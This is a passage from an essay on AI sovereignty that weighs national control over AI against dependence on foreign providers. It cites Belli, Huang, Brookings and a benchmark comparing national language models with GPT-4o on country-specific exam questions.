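The last position is that nations should choose. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, argues that a country should be able to understand AI systems, switch between providers and adapt the systems to its own language and culture. He does not ask every country to build everything itself, which he considers impossible for most. His best argument is that a country that depends on a few foreign companies has to accept their defaults, while one that can switch or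 adapt has bargaining power. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning* makes a similar case for communities, arguing that a few Western developers now decide what counts as harm or humour in languages such as Kannada and Amharic.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that a national AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, notes that countries which follow Huang's advice will mostly buy Nvidia's chips. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* accepts cultural inclusion as a legitimate aim but warns that "sovereign AI" can become a cover for protectionism.

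National models have not always done better than foreign ones on questions about their own countries. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from sources such as school, civil service and citizenship exams. GPT-4o got 88% of the Korean questions right, compared with 72% for the Korean model HyperClovaX, and it beat a Thai model on Thai questions by 27 percentage points. However, China's Qwen2 beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions, by 85% to 82%. These questions test knowledge about a country, but they don't test whether a model's advice suits the people there.

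The deeper objection to national models is that people within a country disagree. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *A Canadian Cloud Is Not Enough* supports AI that works well across Canada's communities but rejects building in a single set of "Canadian values", because values differ between provinces and generations. Belli would judge a sovereignty project by whether it makes the country freer to choose. A national model trained on what most citizens approve of could pass that test and still give the woman with the unwanted suitor the same advice her neighbours give.
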